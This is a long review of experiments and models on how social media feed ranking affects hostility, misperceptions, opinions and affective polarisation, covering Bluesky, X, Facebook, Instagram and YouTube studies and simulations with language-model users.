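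A referee doubted that the comparison of content tested anything, since a feed designed to demote toxic posts will obviously contain fewer of them. Brady and colleagues replied that people can write in moral and emotional terms without being toxic, so demoting toxic posts would not necessarily reduce moral and emotional ones. The reply is fair, but the objection still applies to toxicity. Comparing the engagement-based and chronological feeds is more informative, because nobody designed the engagement-based feed to favour toxicity.

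The measurements depend on the classifiers' accuracy. When two researchers checked samples by hand, the classifiers matched their judgements on 82% of posts for moral language and 76% for emotion, but only 62% for whether a post was about social groups. The team replaced the last classifier with a language model that reached 80%. With the new labels, engagement ranking appeared to amplify posts about social groups more than the team had first measured.

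### What people took to be normal

The experiment mainly tested whether feeds distort people's idea of what others think and do. Brady and colleagues reasoned that someone who keeps seeing hostile posts may conclude that most users write them and most people find them acceptable. They expected the engagement-based feed to have this effect and the diversified feed to reduce it.

Every week, participants estimated what share of Bluesky's posts were political, toxic and so on, and the researchers subtracted the true share to measure the error. The errors were large whichever feed participants had. Before the election, those with the chronological feed overestimated the share of political posts by about 37 percentage points and the share of toxic posts by about 33.

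Before the election, users of the engagement-based feed estimated the share of toxic posts to be 3.8 points lower than users of the chronological feed did, and the share of political posts 3.2 points lower. These lower estimates were closer to the truth, because a positive score on the researchers' scale means overestimation. The supplement to the paper nevertheless describes the engagement group's estimates as less accurate overall. After the election the differences between the two groups were no longer significant. The diversified feed made no detectable difference to any of these estimates compared with the engagement-based feed.

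Unexpectedly, users of the engagement-based feed also thought other people found toxic political posts less appropriate than users of the chronological feed did. The gap was about 5 points on a 100-point scale, both before and after the election, and the diversified feed partly closed it. Seeing more toxic posts may make people more aware that others object to them, though the experiment can't confirm this.

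The result for perceived animosity was closer to the researchers' prediction. Participants rated how much Democrats and Republicans dislike each other. According to a referee's summary, those with the chronological feed perceived less dislike than those with the engagement-based feed. A feed can apparently make the two parties seem more hostile to each other without making people think toxic posts are more common.

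### Enjoyment, use and behaviour

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the redesign reduced the amplification of toxic content without spoiling people's experience of the platform. Participants rated statements about their experience, including whether they enjoyed using Bluesky and intended to keep using it. Their experience matters because platforms might resist a milder feed for fear that users will find it dull.

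The diversified group also logged in about as often as the engagement-based group before the election, with an estimated difference of 0.17 logins a week and a standard error of 1.28. This is weak evidence about commercial platforms, because the study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. People who were free to leave might have behaved differently. The enjoyment ratings are better evidence, though they come from people who stayed to the end.

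The feeds had no clear effect on what people did. Users of the engagement-based feed were no more likely than others to like, share, comment on or write toxic, political, moral or emotional posts, and the diversified feed didn't make its users less likely to do so. But the margin of error is wide, because participants rarely engaged with such posts. In a calculation requested by a referee, Brady and colleagues could rule out only falls of more than about 50 to 70% and rises of more than about 100 to 175% for most kinds of post. Engagement with moral or political posts could have risen by half without the study detecting it.

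An earlier experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues went further and hid toxic posts altogether. Brady and colleagues cite it as having reduced users' engagement with toxic content. The two findings are compatible because people can't reply to hidden posts, while the diversified feed left some toxic posts in place. The Bluesky study was also too imprecise to detect a modest change.

### From hostile posts to hostile people

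In the Twitter and Bluesky studies, engagement ranking showed people more angry and toxic political posts than a chronological feed did. It is much less certain whether engagement ranking makes people dislike their political opponents more.

The 0.17 SD drop in feelings about the other side on Twitter comes from questions participants answered right after reading each post. Someone who has just read an opponent's insult may well feel worse about opponents for a minute but recover by the evening. Milli and colleagues say the change may not last, and point out that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on general feelings over a longer period. The 0.17 SD figure also doesn't convert into degrees on the feeling thermometer.

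The Bluesky study followed people for eight weeks and measured their animosity with a feeling thermometer. According to the same referee's summary, participants with the chronological feed felt less animosity themselves than those with the engagement-based feed. This is the most direct evidence here that ranking affects dislike, but Brady and colleagues had changed the measure from a main outcome to an exploratory one before the study began. Referees had warned that the sample was too small. One referee estimated that the original plan could detect effects of 0.10 SD or more, while a much larger experiment by Levy, with 17,635 people, had found effects on affective polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD. If a small study does detect an effect of that size, its estimate is likely to be too large.

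Eight weeks of engagement ranking made people's views on issues at most slightly more extreme, and may have had no effect. Participants gave their positions on abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes and health care, and the researchers measured how far each position was from the middle of a 100-point scale. Before the election, the engagement-based group was on average 0.46 points more extreme than the chronological group (confidence interval −0.84 to 1.77).

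In the re-ranking test by Piccardi and colleagues, demoting hostile posts on X until people saw very few of them raised warmth towards the other party by only about two degrees. Switching from engagement ranking to a chronological feed still leaves many hostile posts in the feed, so it probably has a smaller effect on feelings.

These comparisons may still understate the long-term effects of engagement ranking. The chronological feed in the Twitter study contained posts by people who had learned what the algorithm rewards, and participants may have found those people's accounts through its recommendations. If ranking had already made the posts angrier, the comparison would not measure that effect.

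## How feeds, users and creators change one another over time

Ranking posts can change users and creators. A small model shows how these changes could build up, and why they usually do not become disastrous.

### A small model of the loop

Suppose that 10% of the posts in a feed are hostile and that each draws twice as much engagement as any other post. The algorithm then fills the next feed in proportion to the engagement each kind received. Out of every 100 posts, the 10 hostile ones earn 20 units of engagement and the other 90 earn 90, so the next feed is 20/110, or 18%, hostile. If the hostile share is p, the rule is:

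next share = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

The share of hostile posts in the feed rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 47% over three rounds. The ratio of hostile to other posts doubles each round, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9 and 8:9, so hostile posts soon fill nearly the whole feed.

If staff halve the weight of engagement with hostile posts at the start, the share stays at 10%. If they wait three rounds, the same correction only holds it at 47%, and they have to cut the weight further to bring it down. At a quarter of the original weight, the share falls to 31%, 18% and then 10% over the next three rounds.

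Real feeds don't escalate like this. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew estimate that only 8% of the tweets in users' timelines were political, let alone hostile.

Limited supply slows the loop. A feed needs new posts every day, and if 10% of each day's new posts are hostile, doubling their engagement raises their share of the feed to 18% and keeps it there. Boredom also slows the loop. Someone who has answered two insults may scroll past the third. If hostile posts lose their advantage once they fill 30% of the feed, their share settles at about 30%. Users leaving could either weaken or strengthen the loop. A platform that loses users has a reason to change its ranking, but if the users who dislike hostility leave first, those who remain will engage with it more.

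So the loop can compound only if something carries over from one day's feed to the next. That could be users' tastes, how they interpret what they read, or what creators choose to post.

### When the feed changes what people want

Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them strongly engage more. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that an algorithm that maximises engagement over months therefore does better if users drift towards those tastes. No engineer has to intend this. An algorithm scores the same on ordinary engagement measures whether it satisfies a taste the user already had or replaces it with a new one.

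Carroll and colleagues tested recommendation algorithms on simulated users, whose tastes changed according to an existing model of preference change. An algorithm that learned by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. An algorithm designed only to satisfy users' current tastes did the same, but less strongly.

Their remedy is to compare a user's tastes with those the user would have developed without the algorithm, which they approximate with a feed of random items. If a user values a post at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.3 after the random feed, the difference of 0.6 is added to a penalty, and designers can train the algorithm to keep the total small. On this measure, the long-run algorithm scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than an algorithm trained with the penalty.

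Designers would still have to decide which changes of taste are acceptable. People can change their minds for good reasons, and the penalty discourages some harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The experiment shows that the problem can arise, but not how common it is. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommendation algorithms have on preferences.

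### When two sides read the same feed differently

People often read mixed evidence as support for their own side, a habit known as biased assimilation, so even a balanced feed can move people's opinions further apart. Dandekar, Goel and Lee based a 2013 model of polarisation on this habit.

A reader who leans 60% towards a policy might see five posts for it and five against. If she weights all ten equally, the evidence averages 50% and her view moves towards the middle. If she gives the favourable posts a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.4, the evidence averages 60% and her view stays the same. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it averages 80% and she moves further towards the policy. An opponent with the opposite bias moves further against the policy after reading the same ten posts.

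*Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation* (Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues, 2021) uses "biased assimilation" a little differently, to mean a tendency to adopt opinions that resemble one's own. It adds a "backfire effect", in which meeting the opposite opinion makes people more extreme.

Models of this kind can support opposite corrections. In the model in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, people ignore opinions very different from their own, and an algorithm that favours like-minded contacts splits them into more groups, with a greater average distance between opinions. This seems to support showing people more of the other side. In the model in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, however, people react against the other party. Two parties of about equal size can reach a consensus when they see a fair sample of everyone's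 choices, but seeing too much of the other party may polarise them. The choice between these corrections depends on how real people react, which is an assumption in both models rather than a finding.

A designer can also change who delivers an argument. Readers may find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome argument from someone on their own side. One of the algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes, such as a liberal organisation taking a conservative position. They cite Dandekar, Goel and Lee's model among their reasons for trying it.

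### When creators learn what ranks well

People who post for an audience can see which of their posts succeed and write more like them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Frimer and colleagues, who found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the politicians learning that uncivil tweets drew approval. The study was observational, so it can't cleanly separate this cause from other changes in American politics.

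In the small model, the limited supply of hostile posts stopped the feedback loop, but creators can restart it by making more of them. If half of all new posts come from people who copy the mix they see in the feed, and the other half stay 10% hostile, the hostile share rises until it reaches 25% of new posts and 40% of the feed. It settles there because 25 hostile posts in every 100 earn 50 units of engagement against 75 for the rest, which gives them 40% of the feed. If only a fifth of new posts come from people who adapt, hostile posts settle at about 22% of the feed. These fractions are invented, but they show that the long-run effect of ranking depends heavily on how many creators respond to it.

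The same incentive could help correct the polarising effects. Stray and colleagues expect that creators, including journalists and politicians, might write more constructive posts if the main platforms ranked such posts higher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider interventions aimed at creators neglected, even though a small number of influential accounts shape much of what others see. For example, paying creators less for a type of content would probably reduce its supply.

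Creators might also learn to score well on the measure without changing their message. If a classifier gives higher scores to posts with a reasonable tone, a creator can still express contempt for the other party in calm, well-organised paragraphs.

### Simulating a correction

Outside researchers can't change the ranking for everyone on a real platform, so some have built simulated ones. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) created 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-3.5 with a persona based on a respondent to a large American election survey. The users shared news stories from 1 July 2020, then liked and commented on one another's posts for roughly one simulated day.

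The researchers compared three feeds. One ranked posts from followed accounts by likes and comments, and another ranked posts from everyone in the same way. The third used bridging, which favours posts that people on opposing sides both rate well. It ranked each post by how many likes it got from the party opposed to its author. The table shows the researchers' index of contact between the parties as percentages. Toxicity is an automated score from 0 to 1.

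| Feed | Toxicity | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 6% | 2% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

The bridging feed had the most contact between the parties and the least toxicity. Some of that contact follows from the design, since the feed promotes posts that opponents have already liked. The low toxicity is more interesting because the ranking rule doesn't take toxicity into account. But the simulation covers only one day, so it can't show whether people would learn to write posts that exploit the rule.

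One of the researchers, Petter Törnberg, got less encouraging results in a later simulation that let the network of followers grow. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) again used 500 simulated users, who could post, repost and follow one another over 10,000 steps. Each user saw five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from strangers. Before any correction, only about 8% of the links between users crossed party lines, and the most-followed 10% of users had 75 to 80% of all followers. Users with more extreme views had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

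They then tried six corrections in deliberately extreme forms:

- A chronological feed cut the largest following from about 203 users to 56, but it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.
- Promoting less-reposted content also spread attention more evenly, though by less, and left partisan clustering unchanged.
- Showing more posts from the other party had little effect, because users kept engaging with their own side.
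- Promoting posts that a classifier rated high for empathy and reasoning raised the share of links across party lines from about 8% to 13%. It also weakened the advantage of extreme users, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Hiding follower and repost counts barely affected clustering or inequality, and neither did hiding users' biographies.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the trouble may come more from the way networks grow through emotional sharing than from the algorithm. They go too far in saying that it arose without any recommendation algorithm, because half of each user's original feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for their popularity. The test of a chronological feed supports their conclusion better, because partisan clustering persisted.

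A model fitted to real behaviour produces a different result on clustering. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. Its model first estimates which posts each user sees, then how likely the user is to retweet them, so a researcher can change the feed without changing how the user responds to posts. In 54 of 55 months, the model described the next month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy.

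When Pisani and colleagues gave everyone a simulated chronological feed, the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more in every run. With only 10% of users on that feed, audiences were less segregated in 86% of runs. Users made 1.5 fewer retweets a month on average. The researchers also designed a ranking that increased retweets by 3.8 per user, but it reduced segregation and increased the variety of sources only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed.

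The two simulations define a chronological feed differently, which may explain their disagreement. Pisani and colleagues let users see only accounts they had retweeted the month before, and users couldn't form new ties. Larooij and Törnberg let users choose new accounts to follow, and users chose accounts on their own side. The Italian model also treats the number of posts by politicians and outlets as fixed, so it leaves out how creators would respond to a new ranking. None of these simulations measured whether anyone came to like the other party more.

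### Why simulated users are weak evidence

A language model can write a plausible reply from a Republican pensioner without predicting what such a person would do. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations that use language models to imitate people, and finds that many relied on someone's judgement that the behaviour looked believable. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that language models tend to exaggerate stereotypes of social groups, and may appear to discover patterns that they are repeating from their training data. Even reproducing a real pattern, such as partisan clustering, doesn't establish its cause, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

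Simulated users are a particularly doubtful guide to hostility. Törnberg and colleagues note that training makes language models more polite than real social media users. In the other direction, the review describes a test in which simulated Reddit users followed other users' likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. That test used OASIS, the software Li and colleagues used to build their simulation of 13,835 users in November 2026.

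In a simulation by Li and colleagues, adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of users' actions. Moving the two posts to first and third place raised it to 40.8%. The researchers compared the effect of adding posts with an experiment on people and found it similar in direction and in strength per added post. They made no such comparison for the much larger effect of position. Each simulated user read all 40 posts at once, so the effect of position may have little to do with how people scroll. Li and colleagues recommend such simulations for choosing which ideas to test on people, and the results support little beyond that use.

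### Changing one feed and changing everyone's

Experiments on real users have a different weakness. They can underestimate the effect of changing everyone's feed, because creators don't adapt when only one person's feed changes. In the small model with adapting creators, the feed had settled at 40% hostile posts, while 25% of new posts were hostile. If researchers remove the extra weight of hostile engagement for one person, that person's feed falls to 25% hostile and stays there, because everyone else keeps posting as before. If the platform removes it for all users, their feeds also fall to 25% at first, but creators then see less hostility and write less of it, and the share drops towards 10%. The experiment on one person would therefore measure a fall of 15 percentage points, when the full effect is 30.

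Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments on social media usually underestimate effects in this way. In their main example, Facebook showed some American users a message with a button to share that they had voted. The message produced 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

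Resharing also makes it harder to compare the groups in an experiment, because people with a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and reshared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why Piccardi and colleagues' re-ranking of X changed feelings more than earlier experiments on Facebook had. The browser extension in the X experiment demoted hostile posts regardless of how they had reached the feed.

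A few weeks with a new feed may also be too short to undo the effects of years with the old one. People may, for instance, keep following accounts that the old algorithm led them to.

Stray and colleagues accept that their experiment couldn't measure the effects of changing everyone's feed, but they expect that doing so would produce a larger effect than the one they found. They cite experiments suggesting that less polarised people like and share less polarising content, which would improve their friends' feeds too.

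There are also reasons to expect the effect to shrink. Creators have no reason to evade a classifier while it affects only a few thousand volunteers, but they may find ways round it once it affects their whole audience. Users who enjoy political fights may move to another platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves give the example of fact-checking notes, which looked better in experiments than at scale. The notes reduce the sharing of misleading posts, but often arrive after a post has spread.

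A platform-wide change seems likely to affect what people see more than a change to only some users' feeds, because it removes hostile reshares as well as hostile recommendations. There is much less evidence on whether its effect on how people feel would also be larger. Facebook designed the voting message to spread between friends, and researchers can't assume that warmth towards opponents spreads in the same way.

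An experiment could test this by assigning whole groups of connected users to the same feed. Platforms have long tested their own products this way, and researchers have randomised whole Reddit communities and municipalities, but the academic experiments run with Meta assigned users individually. Assigning groups makes the estimates less precise, because a thousand people in ten groups provide far less information than a thousand people assigned separately. The effects on affective polarisation are already small enough to be hard to detect.

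## What happens when the algorithm is switched off or on

The simplest way to correct a feed algorithm is to turn it off and show people the newest posts from the accounts they follow. This needs no raters or classifiers, because users have already chosen the accounts. It also appeals to governments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, as Pisani and colleagues note. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, September 2026) reported on a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default. Two large experiments, one on Facebook and Instagram and the other on X, have tested how such a feed affects people's politics.

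### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months, while a control group kept the platforms' usual ranking. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the study, which appeared in Science in 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.

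People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. The volunteers were already heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The switch therefore cut daily use by about a fifth.

The chronological feed also changed what users saw, though not always for the better. The table shows the average share of each of three kinds of post, and how much the chronological feed changed it.

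| Type of post | Facebook: share of feed | Facebook: relative change | Instagram: share of feed | Instagram: relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

These large percentage changes involve a small number of posts. In every hundred posts on Facebook, the chronological feed showed one or two fewer uncivil posts, about two more political posts and two more from untrustworthy sources. It also showed people more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

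The researchers detected no effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues or political knowledge. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 SD after about six weeks. The margin of error was also about 0.03 SD in either direction. On the 1978 American scale, 0.03 SD is 0.8 points of the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. The result is therefore consistent with a change of a point or so, but not with a large one.

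### The emergency measures

For part of the experiment, the control group's feed was not Facebook's normal one. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of these changes. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November, so roughly seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks were affected.

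Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the ranked Facebook feed and, given the reported 68.8% increase, about 4.4% of the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by the full 24%, normal ranking would have shown about 3.4%. Switching to a chronological feed would then have raised exposure by roughly 28%, less than half the reported increase. The true correction is uncertain because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

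According to Courthouse News, Guess and colleagues agreed that their results applied only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, but said their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures. The critique seriously weakens the idea that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It does less to weaken the finding on polarisation, because Bagchi and colleagues didn't measure polarisation, but nobody knows whether a comparison with Facebook's normal ranking would have given the same result.

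Another experiment from the same project, also run during the 2020 election, makes it less likely that untrustworthy news hid a benefit of the chronological feed. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months. They found no measurable effect on any of the many outcomes they measured, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources.

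### X in 2023

The Meta experiment could test only what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

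They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks. At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers compared people who were assigned to switch feeds with people who had started on the same feed and were assigned to stay on it. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

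The table shows the differences between switchers and stayers in percentage points.

| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
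| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. All the effects of switching it on are statistically significant except the one for following activists, but they are imprecise. The one for Zelensky, for instance, could be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. None of the effects of switching it off is significant.

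Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indices. Switching the algorithm on moved policy priorities by 0.11 SD, views of the Trump investigations by 0.08 SD and views of the war in Ukraine by 0.12 SD. It moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 SD, and not in the liberal direction.

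Seven weeks of a new feed changed what some people thought about Ukraine, but affective polarisation didn't change whether the algorithm was switched on or off. On an index that combines affective polarisation with party identification, switching on made a difference of −0.004 SD and switching off 0.002 SD. The published p-values imply margins of error of roughly 0.03 SD, about as narrow as in the Meta experiment.

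The change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure. If that pattern is real, the algorithm may have pushed the two sides further apart on issues without changing how much they disliked each other.

### Why switching off did not reverse the change

To find out what the algorithm was promoting, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked feed, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

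X's algorithm could have produced these results without anyone at the company deliberately favouring conservatives. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever political content was most engaging, which at that time and place happened to be conservative.

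The researchers explain the lopsided result by which accounts users chose to follow. Someone who turns on "For you" may see a post by an unfamiliar conservative activist and follow them. The activist's posts then also appear in "Following", so switching back doesn't remove them. Among participants whose accounts the researchers could examine, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who didn't. People who switched it off kept following much the same accounts.

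The extension recorded both feeds whichever one a person was using, so the researchers could check part of this explanation directly. Seven weeks with the algorithm on changed people's chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

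Too few participants alone can't explain the lack of an effect from switching the algorithm off, because that comparison had about three times as many people as the one for switching it on. To undo the effect of switching on, switching off would have had to lower the overall index by about 0.12 SD, and the results rule out a fall of more than about 0.03 SD.

A more serious problem is that no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that its effects persist comes from comparing two different groups, and the people who began with a chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain some of it.

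X has since replaced the system they studied, but the two feeds still differ. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarising content in "For You" than in "Following".

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers can also test an algorithm by making it worse and seeing whether people's views become more polarised. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans in total. They used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage and rearranged YouTube's own recommendations.

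In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. On average, participants watched for 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but opinions hardly moved. Liberals' choices became 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives' choices became 12 points less liberal. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers found only two changes in opinion, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative.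 The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating series had no detectable extra effect. In the researchers' data, YouTube's real recommendations didn't escalate, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

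These results are informative even though they come from 23-minute sessions, because short videos can change opinions. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which clips of about a minute shifted views on immigration and welfare, and in their own study the side taken by the opening video had a small effect on moderates. A bigger weakness is that the two algorithms differed by only one recommendation in four. The researchers also selected videos for their position on a policy, not for their hostility to the other party, so the experiments are a better test of whether algorithms change opinions than of whether they make people dislike one another. They also cannot rule out effects that take years or occur only in a small, susceptible group.

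### Competing explanations

One explanation for these null results is that algorithms matter little. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that people who see a lot of extreme content have mostly gone looking for it. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to such channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, people turned to similar sites and consumed as much fringe content as before. Experiments that got Americans to stop using Facebook altogether also had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, though they did reduce disagreement over issues.

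If Budak and colleagues are right, no change to a feed should have much effect on how people feel about the other party. Both chronological-feed experiments fit that prediction. But Budak and colleagues' evidence about who sees what concerns false and extremist content, and their review explicitly excludes divisive content. A sarcastic post about Republicans or Democrats is neither false nor extremist, and people can come across one without looking for it.

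Cunningham also doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content, and other countries have not seen a similar rise. Yet he doesn't think the Meta experiments settle the question, because they changed individual users' feeds for only a few weeks, after Facebook had already reduced the amount of partisan content. His rough estimate is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD, more than half the growth in American polarisation since 1978. The multiplier is little more than an educated guess, but it illustrates how a small null result could be consistent with a large total effect.

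Gauthier and colleagues explain Meta's null result differently. Facebook users had already had a ranked feed for years, so they still followed the accounts it had led them to after it was turned off. This explanation predicts that switching an algorithm on will have effects that switching it off doesn't undo, as happened with opinions on X. It doesn't explain the results for affective polarisation, which didn't change even when people switched the algorithm on.

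The experiments may have been too short. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties take longer to change than views on current events. If effects build up slowly, people who have used a ranked feed for years should differ more from chronological users than people who have used one for seven weeks do. Their data on opinions show no sign of this. After seven weeks, 25.2% of the new users of the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 23.4% of those who had been using it all along. The shares with a negative or neutral view of Zelensky were 40.9% and 41%. The two groups differed in other ways, so this is only a hint, and feelings could still change more slowly than opinions.

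The last possibility is that a chronological feed is the wrong comparison, because it is a clumsy way to reduce hostility. On Facebook it left more than half of the uncivil posts in place and added political posts. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) adds that people learn from ranking what to post, and an experiment on individual users' feeds can't undo that. If the comparison is the problem, demoting hostile posts directly should change feelings when a chronological feed doesn't. Piccardi and colleagues' re-ranking test supports this, since it raised warmth towards the other party by about two degrees in a week. The result also counts against the idea that feelings are too rigid to change in a few weeks.

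In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, the chronological feed apparently did reduce animosity. But that result was exploratory, and it came from a much smaller sample and a feed that drew on posts from the whole platform. The Meta and X experiments are therefore better evidence about the kind of feed governments have in mind.

The results on feelings towards the other party fit best with a small effect that depends on how much hostility a change removes from the feed. The evidence from X suggests that the algorithm's effects on opinions persist after it is switched off. A chronological default would therefore probably do little for people who have used a ranked feed for years. It might do more for new users, by keeping the algorithm from influencing whom they follow.

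## Changing what gets shared and whose posts appear

A platform can keep ranking posts by predicted engagement but change which posts the algorithm has to rank. It can remove reshared posts from the feed, show more or fewer posts from one political side, or ask people to think before they post. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta ran two other Facebook experiments alongside their test of the chronological feed. One removed reshares, and the other demoted like-minded accounts.

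### A feed without reshares

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months. Reshares made up about a quarter of the posts people saw on Facebook, according to *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, a summary of the experiment by the think tank R Street.

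These volunteers saw much less political news, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. They also clicked and reacted less. But they ended up knowing less about the news, by about 0.07 SD. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared posts come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so resharing leaves people better informed on balance. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also reports a loss of news knowledge among French users who deactivated Facebook for an experiment during the 2022 presidential election.

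Guess and colleagues detected no change in affective polarisation or in disagreement over issues, though they had expected polarisation to fall. The margin of error for affective polarisation was about ±0.03 SD, as in the chronological-feed experiment. R Street also reports no detectable change in support for political violence or trust in the media.

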